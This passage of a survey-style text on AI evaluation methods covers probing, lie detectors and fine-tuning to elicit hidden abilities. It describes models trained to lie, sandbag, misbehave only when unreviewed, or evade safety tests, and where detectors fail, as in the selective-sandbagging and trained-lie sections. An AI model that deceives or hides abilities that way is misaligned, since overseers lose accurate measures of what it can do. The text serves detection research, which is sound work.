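Removing one direction may leave the same property readable from others. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed directions repeatedly. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They stopped when a new classifier did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction step. If BERT uses the property to predict words, its predictions should become less accurate.

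They used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the prediction step, to see whether the missing property could account for the damage. These are the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict, where its accuracy was 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
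|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing information about the 45 part-of-speech tags, however, lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did, and restoring the correct tags brought accuracy back to 92.7%.

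Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence for this is weaker. They removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Adding the correct relations back raised accuracy to only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other useful information too.

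Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

Even for phrase boundaries, the result applies only to the final prediction step, and earlier layers may already have used the information. The effect also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The method also removes only information that linear classifiers can find, so the model could still use information encoded nonlinearly.

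### Truth probes and role-play

Some researchers hope to detect lies with a probe for whether a model takes a statement to be true. This assumes that the direction the probe reads affects the model's answer. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, tested this assumption by asking models to play a European scholar living in 1500.

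When models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families answered in character, they called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in the year 1500 "true", compared with 3% to 6% normally. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true". If the persona had changed the answers by moving the models along the probes' directions, removing those directions should have undone most of the effect, but it reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%.

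Ghosh then trained a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings predicted the answers well, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction contributed little to them, accounting for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when LoRA training produced the persona.

Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. The models could hold a second copy of the same information, as in the example of p and q, or encode it nonlinearly. Later layers may also compensate for what an evaluator removes. The experiment is still good evidence that the persona did not affect the answer mainly through these directions.

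A persona might also shift the probe's output towards "true" for every old-fashioned claim, whether or not the character would have believed it. *When role playing do models believe what they say*, another post on role-play, describes a control for this, which compares falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both are false today, so a difference between them reflects the character's beliefs.

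### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

Researchers usually test lie detectors on models that have been told to lie in a prompt, but evaluators may need to detect lying that a model learned in training. In *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested whether detectors that catch prompted lies also catch lies learned in training.

Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it is false, so they needed models whose beliefs they could check. They trained 13 *model organisms*, models given a known flaw so that researchers can test methods of finding it. Some, for example, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. To make each one, they described the behaviour in a prompt and collected the model's reasoning and answers. They had another model make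 small edits to this text, then fine-tuned the original model on the edited text without the prompt. To check that the finished models held the intended beliefs, they looked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and removed any response that showed no clear sign of them.

Written reasoning may not reflect what a model computes, so the researchers also tested some of the beliefs on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Qwen 3.5 models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. The models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

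The study tested two activation probes. The Apollo probe averages its score over the tokens of an answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations when the model replies "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question asking whether it lied. A third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50:

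| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues trained every detector separately on each model organism, so the drop does not come from applying old weights to changed activations. Part of it comes from the alarm threshold, which they set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The Apollo probe still scored lies higher than honest answers 75% of the time, but at that threshold it was barely better than guessing.

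The trained models in the table also lied about different subjects, as well as for a different reason. Cooney and colleagues separated these two effects by using prompts to produce the same lies about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly on these prompted lies, so the kind of lie was already a problem for them. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that training caused its decline.

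An evaluator who tested only on prompted lies could easily have missed these problems, because all four of the study's detectors did better on those lies when the models were more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had verified the models' beliefs by inspecting that same reasoning. The model organisms also came from only two closely related models, and deception that arises in other ways might be easier or harder to detect. Evaluators should therefore validate a probe on models that acquired the behaviour in the way the evaluators are worried about, and treat success on prompted lies as preliminary.

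### When the causal test has too much capacity

An evaluator can swap activations along a fixed direction without fitting anything else. But researchers often train a map to find what to swap, and a powerful map can produce the result itself, just as a powerful probe can.

Consider the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". One algorithm for this task first records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model follows it, researchers use a method called distributed alignment search:

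1. Run the model on two sentences and use an invertible map φ to turn each internal vector into new coordinates.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to the giver's position in the first sentence with those from the second.
3. Reverse φ and run the rest of the model on the result.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Training adjusts φ to make the outputs match as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect match always exists under five conditions:

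- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer gives two inputs the same vector.
- At every layer, each possible output has some vector that produces it.
- The network's layers and neurons can be lined up with the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly. Each vector identifies its input, so φ can in effect look up which two inputs are involved and produce a vector that leads to the required answer. The match would therefore give no information about how the network works.

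Networks with random weights fail the last condition, but Sutter and colleagues found that these networks could be matched to the algorithm too. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task with names, yet a nonlinear map matched untrained models of every size to the algorithm perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect matches throughout training. Linear maps came close to this only once the model was fully trained.

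As Sutter and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that a map exists, but not that one can be learned from limited data or will work on new cases. Their map passed the ordinary test on new sentences but matched poorly when training and testing used different names, so it had probably memorised names. As with probes, evaluators should therefore keep some names out of training and run the same search on an untrained model.

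Another reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps, and that the choice of class should depend on how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear map for a variable it uses, though small recurrent networks can need one. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for nonlinear encodings is stronger, and recommend linear maps only when there is reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh accuracy against the map's complexity.

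### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one feature. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second coordinate controls the verb, which is plural when the coordinate is positive. All the subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is always −1.

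A linear map can read the sum of the two coordinates but change only the second. "The man" has the vector (−1, −1) and "the woman" has (1, −1), so their sums are −2 and 0. Giving the man's vector the woman's sum changes it to (−1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap changes the woman's vector to (1, −3), and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the rule that women take plural verbs, although this model never uses gender to choose a verb.

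The same thing can happen with a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time, and researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry a one. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional space that controlled the carry. Swapping in its value from 18 + 11 could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But the model hardly depended on this space to add. It still got 98.8% right after they removed the space entirely, compared with 99.12% after they removed random spaces of the same size.

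Later layers may have compensated for the loss, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers also disagree about when such a result is misleading. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions involving directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such directions, so their presence alone does not discredit a result. An evaluator who finds that a swap succeeds should therefore also try removal, and report any disagreement between the two results.

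### What each result supports

Each row assumes that the evaluator used new inputs and that random directions of equal size did not produce the same result.

| Result | What the evaluator may claim |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the property accurately | That kind of probe can extract the property from this layer. |
| Removing the probe's directions harms the task | Later layers depend on something in those directions, which may include related properties. |
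| Removing them has no effect | The model does not need those directions here. It may have used the property earlier or have another copy. |
| Adding the direction changes behaviour as predicted | The direction can control the behaviour. The model may not normally use it that way. |
| Swapping along a fixed direction makes the output follow the other input | The difference between the inputs along that direction is enough to change the output. |
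| Swapping through a trained map matches an algorithm, including on unfamiliar items, but fails on an untrained model | The model behaves like the algorithm under swaps found by that class of maps. Removal should also disrupt the task before the evaluator says that the model relies on the variable. |
| A probe detects prompted lies | It detects that kind of lie in the models tested. Lies learned in training need their own test. |

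## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

Evaluators usually start testing for a dangerous capability by asking the model to demonstrate it. A poor answer may mean the model lacks the ability, but it may also come from a badly chosen prompt, a trained refusal or sandbagging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The release version scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

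Evaluators fine-tune a model both to test for hidden capability and to see what anyone with the weights could train it to do, although the training may also teach the model something new.

### Two claims about an ability

An evaluator might want to claim either that a model already has an ability or that it could acquire the ability within a given training budget. Let S(θ, p) be the score of a model with weights θ on prompt p. The model already has the ability if S(θ, p) is high for some reasonable prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and counts a prompt as reasonable only if it does not supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary.

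The ability is within reach of budget B if S(θ′, p) is high for some weights θ′ that training within B can produce. Let R(θ, B) be the set of all such weights. It includes θ itself, since nobody has to spend the budget, and therefore:

max over p of S(θ, p) ≤ max over θ′ in R(θ, B) and p of S(θ′, p)

A high score after fine-tuning shows that an attacker with the same budget could get the model to do the task, whether the training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. The score therefore doesn't establish that the model already had the ability. If the training data included the test answers, the score supports neither claim, since the model may have learned only those answers.

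A low score after fine-tuning counts against both claims only if the training was good enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what counts as good enough for two kinds of risk. To bound what a hostile person could do with a model, a developer needs a red team that plays that person's part with at least as much skill and labour as that person would have. To bound what the model itself might do in use, the developer has to make it show abilities that it could be withholding during the test.

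When fine-tuning teaches the model the task, both bounds err on the side of caution, but the second can become useless. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model would evade safety tests by misbehaving only when it sees the year 2024. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to do that, so success after direct training would be no reason to worry about a particular model.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how to state a claim about what an attacker could achieve with a given budget. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused, fine-tuning hardly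 improved performance.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from training with a web browser. The model therefore probably already had much of the ability, but OpenAI did not need to determine this to estimate what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI used a fairly small training dataset, so an attacker with more data might do better. Such an estimate also goes out of date as training methods improve. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests, but a developer can act on new results only while it still controls the weights.

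### Abilities that the researchers hid themselves

To learn how well fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these *password-locked models* without the password and tested them on held-out problems. The target was the score the models got with the password.

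The experiments used four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

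The small number of training examples is good evidence that the models already had the abilities. One solved problem can show a model what kind of answer to give but can hardly teach it to program. The argument is weaker for MMLU, because a few hundred examples could teach some facts or test-taking habits.

Greenblatt and colleagues also locked one model on both code and mathematics, then trained it on 512 demonstrations from only one of the two. Its performance improved on the other, even when the two had different passwords. On MMLU, how much performance improved on other subjects depended on which subject they trained on.

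The quality of the demonstrations limited how much capability fine-tuning recovered. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up scoring higher than Llama-7B but often far lower than they did with the password. An evaluator who cannot demonstrate a task well may therefore underestimate a model that can do it better.

An evaluator without good demonstrations can reward correct answers instead. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code, but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found more generally in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning can fail to bring out a hidden ability that supervised fine-tuning then recovers.

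Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task, using small models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that were locked later by fine-tuning, though still only a small number.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

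*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of bringing out hidden abilities in password-locked models and in models with a stronger safeguard that disrupts their activations. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a direction to the activations, failed. It also found that only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

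Le and colleagues overturned part of the earlier conclusion about steering. They set the activation's position along a direction v to t, its average position when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount along v. This is the swap from the previous section, except that the new position is an average rather than the value from a single input.

In one small Qwen model, the position along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the position moved from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. Adding too little along v would fail for the same reason.

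Across eleven password-locked models, setting the position to t recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Moving along a random direction recovered almost nothing. On code, the method worked for programming models but was unreliable for a general one.

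This is unusually strong evidence that the model already had the ability. The weights don't change, and every question gets the same value of t, so the edit cannot supply the answers. But Le and colleagues needed examples of the model answering honestly to find v and t, and they got those examples by using the password. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging does not have its password, and would have to find some other setting in which the model answers honestly.

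### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

Evaluators who fine-tune a model can choose test questions whose answers the fine-tuning is less likely to teach. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) studied whether unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, removes the knowledge or only hides it. If they had retrained a model on the missing facts and then asked about the same facts, it could have repeated what they had just taught it.

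They therefore retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on others that nobody could infer from them. One dataset asked for the years of major events in the twentieth century. Learning when one event happened does not reveal the date of another, but it may undo a general tendency to withhold dates. For each dataset, they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. Their measure was the recovery rate:

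recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate for knowledge the model had acquired in pretraining was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, so most of that knowledge was still in the weights.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a model that guessed at random would still have a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. Subtracting 25 points from both models' accuracies would lower a recovery rate of 88% to 83%, so the finding would still hold.

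Deeb and Roger also checked that their facts were independent. They invented names and birth years, then trained a model that had never seen them on some of the pairs. On the other pairs, the model reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also tested a model built to retain the birth years, which answered only 35% correctly. Retraining it on other people's birth years raised its accuracy to 83%.

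A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model might hide each fact separately, in which case training on some would not reveal the rest. The method also works better for facts than for skills. Programming problems share so much that training on some will teach a model to solve others, however carefully the evaluator splits the set.

### Comparison models that lack the ability

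For skills, the evaluator can give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. Any improvement in that model shows how much the training can teach.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models that could serve this purpose. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about potentially dangerous biology. The filtered models had the same design and amount of training as the others, and did about as well on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning usually undoes safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted acquiring the missing knowledge even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

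Deeb and Roger objected that the speed of relearning is hard to interpret without a baseline. If an ability returns after 300 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the model had the ability all along. A filtered model can supply the baseline if it otherwise learns as quickly as the model under test. A smaller or older model may learn more slowly, which would make the model under test look as if it had a hidden ability.

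Comparison models can also expose flaws in the test. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology text, which should not have taught them correct answers, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the training made the models better at exploiting patterns in the original test, where always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%. They therefore also used a version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

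### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator suspects that model A can already do a task it fails when asked. Model B has the same design and general training, but its developer removed everything relevant to the task. The evaluator fine-tunes fresh copies of both on the same demonstrations, then tests them on 400 new questions. All of these numbers are invented:

| Demonstrations | Score of A | Score of B | Gain for A | Gain for B | Difference in gains |
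|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 28% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 62% | 30% | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| 16 | 70% | 36% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 256 | 74% | 52% | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| 4,096 | 78% | 70% | 48 | 42 | 6 |

After one demonstration, A gained 30 points more than B. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 4.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that A already had much of the ability, and the evaluator could strengthen the evidence by repeating the comparison with other single demonstrations.

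After 4,096 demonstrations, the difference has shrunk to 6 points. If the evaluator had tested only at that size, A's score of 78% would have been poor evidence of an earlier ability, because the training alone took B to 70%. The last row is the most useful one for the claim about the budget, because it shows that someone with 4,096 demonstrations could reach 70% even with B, which lacked the ability at first.

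The evaluator should therefore vary the number of demonstrations and report the result for each number. The evaluator should also keep an untouched copy of A for probing, since fine-tuning can distort its features. The next section explains how to measure more precisely what the training supplied, by counting bits and trained parameters.

None of this shows that A was sandbagging. A might have done badly at first because the format was unfamiliar, and one demonstration would fix that too.

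### When honest models improve

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether evaluators can tell sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models, two of them password-locked. A blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. It mainly fine-tuned a model on one correct answer, written by a stronger model, and measured how much the fine-tuned model's score rose.

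This training fully brought out the abilities of both locked models. The blue team used it to catch Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks. It ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges where the other locked model, Oak, underperformed, and so missed Oak. But training also raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, as these results from the game and later analysis show:

| Model | Task | Ability hidden on this task | Gain after one demonstration |
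|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Hacking challenges | 13 points | About 35 points |
| Baobab | Hard science questions | None | 10 points |
| Reference model | Reasoning puzzles | None | 10 points |

The reference model was a small Llama model that the blue team knew to be honest. The blue team kept accusing Baobab of sandbagging because its score rose by 10 points. Oak's result also shows that the size of a gain is a poor estimate of how much capability a model was hiding. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training added capability that the lock had not hidden.

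In tic-tac-toe, the training clearly taught the answer. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen, and one demonstration brought most models, including honest ones, close to a perfect score. The smaller gains are harder to explain, but they may have come from better formatting or reasoning habits, and partly from luck, since the blue team reported whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test itself.

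Testing on tasks outside the training set did not solve the problem. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 on tic-tac-toe, and it is hard to see how that question could have taught it either skill. But the honest reference model also gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles after training on a single coding problem, as many as it gained from training on a puzzle. Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's score on the hacking challenges.

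Redwood Research anticipated the difficulty with Oak. Keeping the training and test tasks separate makes teaching less likely, but a model that sandbags only on the test tasks will never be trained against sandbagging. If ten dangerous tasks are split into two groups of five and a model sandbags on only one task, that task could easily be in the test group. An evaluator who suspects selective sandbagging should therefore also train on examples of the suspect task, and use a comparison model to estimate how much of the gain comes from teaching.

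Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. If training also improves honest models, that is a false alarm for someone looking for deception but useful for measuring what the models can do. The result comes from two locked models built on the same Llama model. Training might work less well on a model that sandbags strategically, for example by performing well whenever it detects training and underperforming elsewhere. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the same kind of task as the evaluation to remove any sandbagging.

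## Measuring how much the training supplied

In the invented comparison of models A and B, one demonstration brought out A's hidden ability, while B, which lacked the ability, needed thousands to perform nearly as well. Counting demonstrations is a crude way to measure what training supplies, because a demonstration can be anything from a single letter to a page of working. Researchers have therefore tried counting the parameters that fine-tuning has to change, or the bits of information it has to add. Both methods rest on the idea that training has to supply much less to elicit an ability than to teach one.

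### Training a handful of parameters

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, treated elicitation as fine-tuning under a tight limit. They chose a few of a pretrained model's parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the result with full fine-tuning. If S₀ is the pretrained model's score, S_k its score after training k parameters, and S_full its score after full fine-tuning, the share of the gap recovered is

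g(k) = (S_k − S₀) / (S_full − S₀)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters.

A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted the relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered. One way to write such a curve is

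g(k) = 1 / (1 + (k₅₀/k)^s)

where k₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and s sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 parameters recover half the gap and 5,000 recover 95%. Then s is about 0.64, and the curve predicts 26% for 10 parameters and 87% for 1,000.

One such curve cannot show that the model had the ability beforehand, because a model learning a new task might produce a curve of the same shape with a larger k₅₀. To separate the two cases, an evaluator would also need curves for models known to lack the ability, trained on the same data with the same method, and their k₅₀ values would have to differ clearly from those of models that already had it. Donoway and colleagues therefore call their result only a potential route to telling elicitation from teaching. They also describe their counts as upper bounds, because fewer parameters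 might be enough if they were chosen better.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show how much the number of trained parameters a model needs depends on the training method. Their adapter multiplies a few trained numbers by fixed random matrices and shares the results across layers, so each number changes weights throughout the model. They trained 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, but supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 83%. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

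Training may also need few parameters because it mainly changes the model's style. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only had to learn to write longer answers. Much of the 15-point gain in their first experiment may also have come from adapting to the test's format. In their second experiment, which used different training problems and a different prompt template, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised the score to 91.8%.

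### Curves with controls

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made the kind of comparison needed to measure how much the training supplied, though for behaviours instead of abilities. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses; one of them left out obvious safety warnings, for example. Each model had a control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompt attack produced the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in the models and their controls.

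Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the misbehaviour without the trigger, updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. For most of the behaviours, the difference between model and control was greatest at 3% to 10%. With too few parameters, neither model learned the behaviour, and with too many, both did. An evaluator therefore has to test several fractions, and the best range depends on the behaviour. For laziness, which meant completing only part of a list, it was 10% to 50%.

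The control can also be a different behaviour in the same model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each behaviour and divided its score after training 5% of an adapter's parameters by its score after training all of them. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but the developer's safety training may have made anger and drug advice harder to teach. Comparing the same behaviour across different models avoids that problem.

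The study gives no cut-off that evaluators could reuse. In one experiment, Gemma-3-27B needed 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters to express as much distress as it did after the whole adapter was trained. In another experiment, 5% was enough. Kane and colleagues also have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or indicates one that isn't there.

### Excess description length

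A parameter count does not show how much information each parameter gained. Donoway, Joren and two co-authors therefore proposed counting bits in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The calculation adapts the online code that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that the model itself now learns:

1. Before the model trains on each label, record its loss on that label: −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct answer.
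2. Add up these losses over the first pass through the data.
3. Finish training, which may take further passes, and measure the average loss on new examples.
4. Multiply that average by the number of training labels, n, and subtract it from the sum.

In symbols, the excess description length is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on example i, ℓ is its loss on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. As in the online code, the sum is the number of bits needed to send the training labels. The second term is the number of bits needed to send n new labels after training. The difference estimates how much information about the task the model gained from the training labels.

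Suppose two models learn the same yes-or-no task and end with the same test loss. These numbers are invented:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total cost before training on each label | 40 bits | 6,000 bits |
| Final test loss | 0.1 bits per label | 0.1 bits per label |
| Cost of the same number of new labels | 10 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Excess description length | 30 bits | 5,000 bits |
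| Excess per label | 0.3 bits | 0.5 bits |

If each model started by guessing, its loss was 1 bit per label at first, 0.9 bits more than at the end. Model C's 30 bits equal the extra loss from guessing about 33 labels and then jumping straight to its final performance. For Model D's 5,000 bits, the equivalent is about 5,600 labels. C therefore needed far less information to reach the same result, as one would expect if it already had most of the ability.

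The paper also predicts how the excess per label changes as the training set grows. In elicitation it falls steadily, because the first few examples supply most of what the model needs. In teaching it may rise at first, because a model may need several pieces of knowledge before it can answer new questions reliably. If a task has 50 equally common parts, an evaluator must draw about 225 random examples on average to include every part.

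### What the number depends on

If the labels are coin flips, each takes about 1 bit to encode before training and new ones still take 1 bit afterwards, so the excess is about zero however long the training lasts. A clearly positive value on randomly shuffled labels would therefore suggest a measurement error. The value can also fall below zero, since a model that memorises random labels may become overconfident about new ones. If 10,000 labels took 1 bit each in the first pass but the final test loss were 1.5 bits per label, the excess would be −5,000 bits. The paper proves that the expected value cannot be negative, but the proof assumes that no training step makes the model worse on average. Evaluators should therefore stop training before the held-out loss starts to rise.

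One example can be enough to specify a task that the model can nearly do already. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might be equally likely to reply with the number, the name of the operation, another sum with the same value, or a full sentence. An example that gives the number takes 2 bits to encode and rules out the other three kinds of reply. Later answers then take almost no bits to encode, because the model could already add.

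On average, a yes-or-no label supplies at most 1 bit about which rule applies, because mutual information cannot exceed the label's entropy. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues that such a label can carry many bits. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then seeing "yes" supplies 10 bits, but this happens only once in 1,024 times. A long demonstration can supply more information than a label because it contains many tokens.

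Learning the answer format can distort early readings. Suppose the example answers all follow the form "The answer is 7", but the model would initially write only "7". The extra words add many bits at first but soon add few, so the excess per example falls, as it would in elicitation, even if the model can't yet do the arithmetic. The excess may rise only later, when the model starts to learn the task itself, so an evaluator who stopped early could mistake teaching for elicitation. Unfamiliar wording also adds bits when the model already has the ability. The paper recommends scoring only the answer tokens or putting all the answers into a standard form.

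An ability that matters on few test questions contributes little to the average saving. If learning a rule saves 1 bit on each question it applies to, but it applies to only 1% of the questions, the average saving is 0.01 bits per question. An evaluator concerned about one dangerous skill should therefore measure it on a dataset about that skill, not on a broad test where it seldom appears.

The value also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose an evaluator retrains model C on 1,000 labels, with a learning rate so low that the model's predictions stay at chance for 333 labels instead of 33. Its excess rises from 30 bits to 300, although the model was the same before training. The order of the examples can also change the result. Evaluators should therefore use the same training settings for every model and average over several orderings. The definition covers only supervised fine-tuning,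 so nobody can yet compare the value directly with the bits a model gains from reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from experiments

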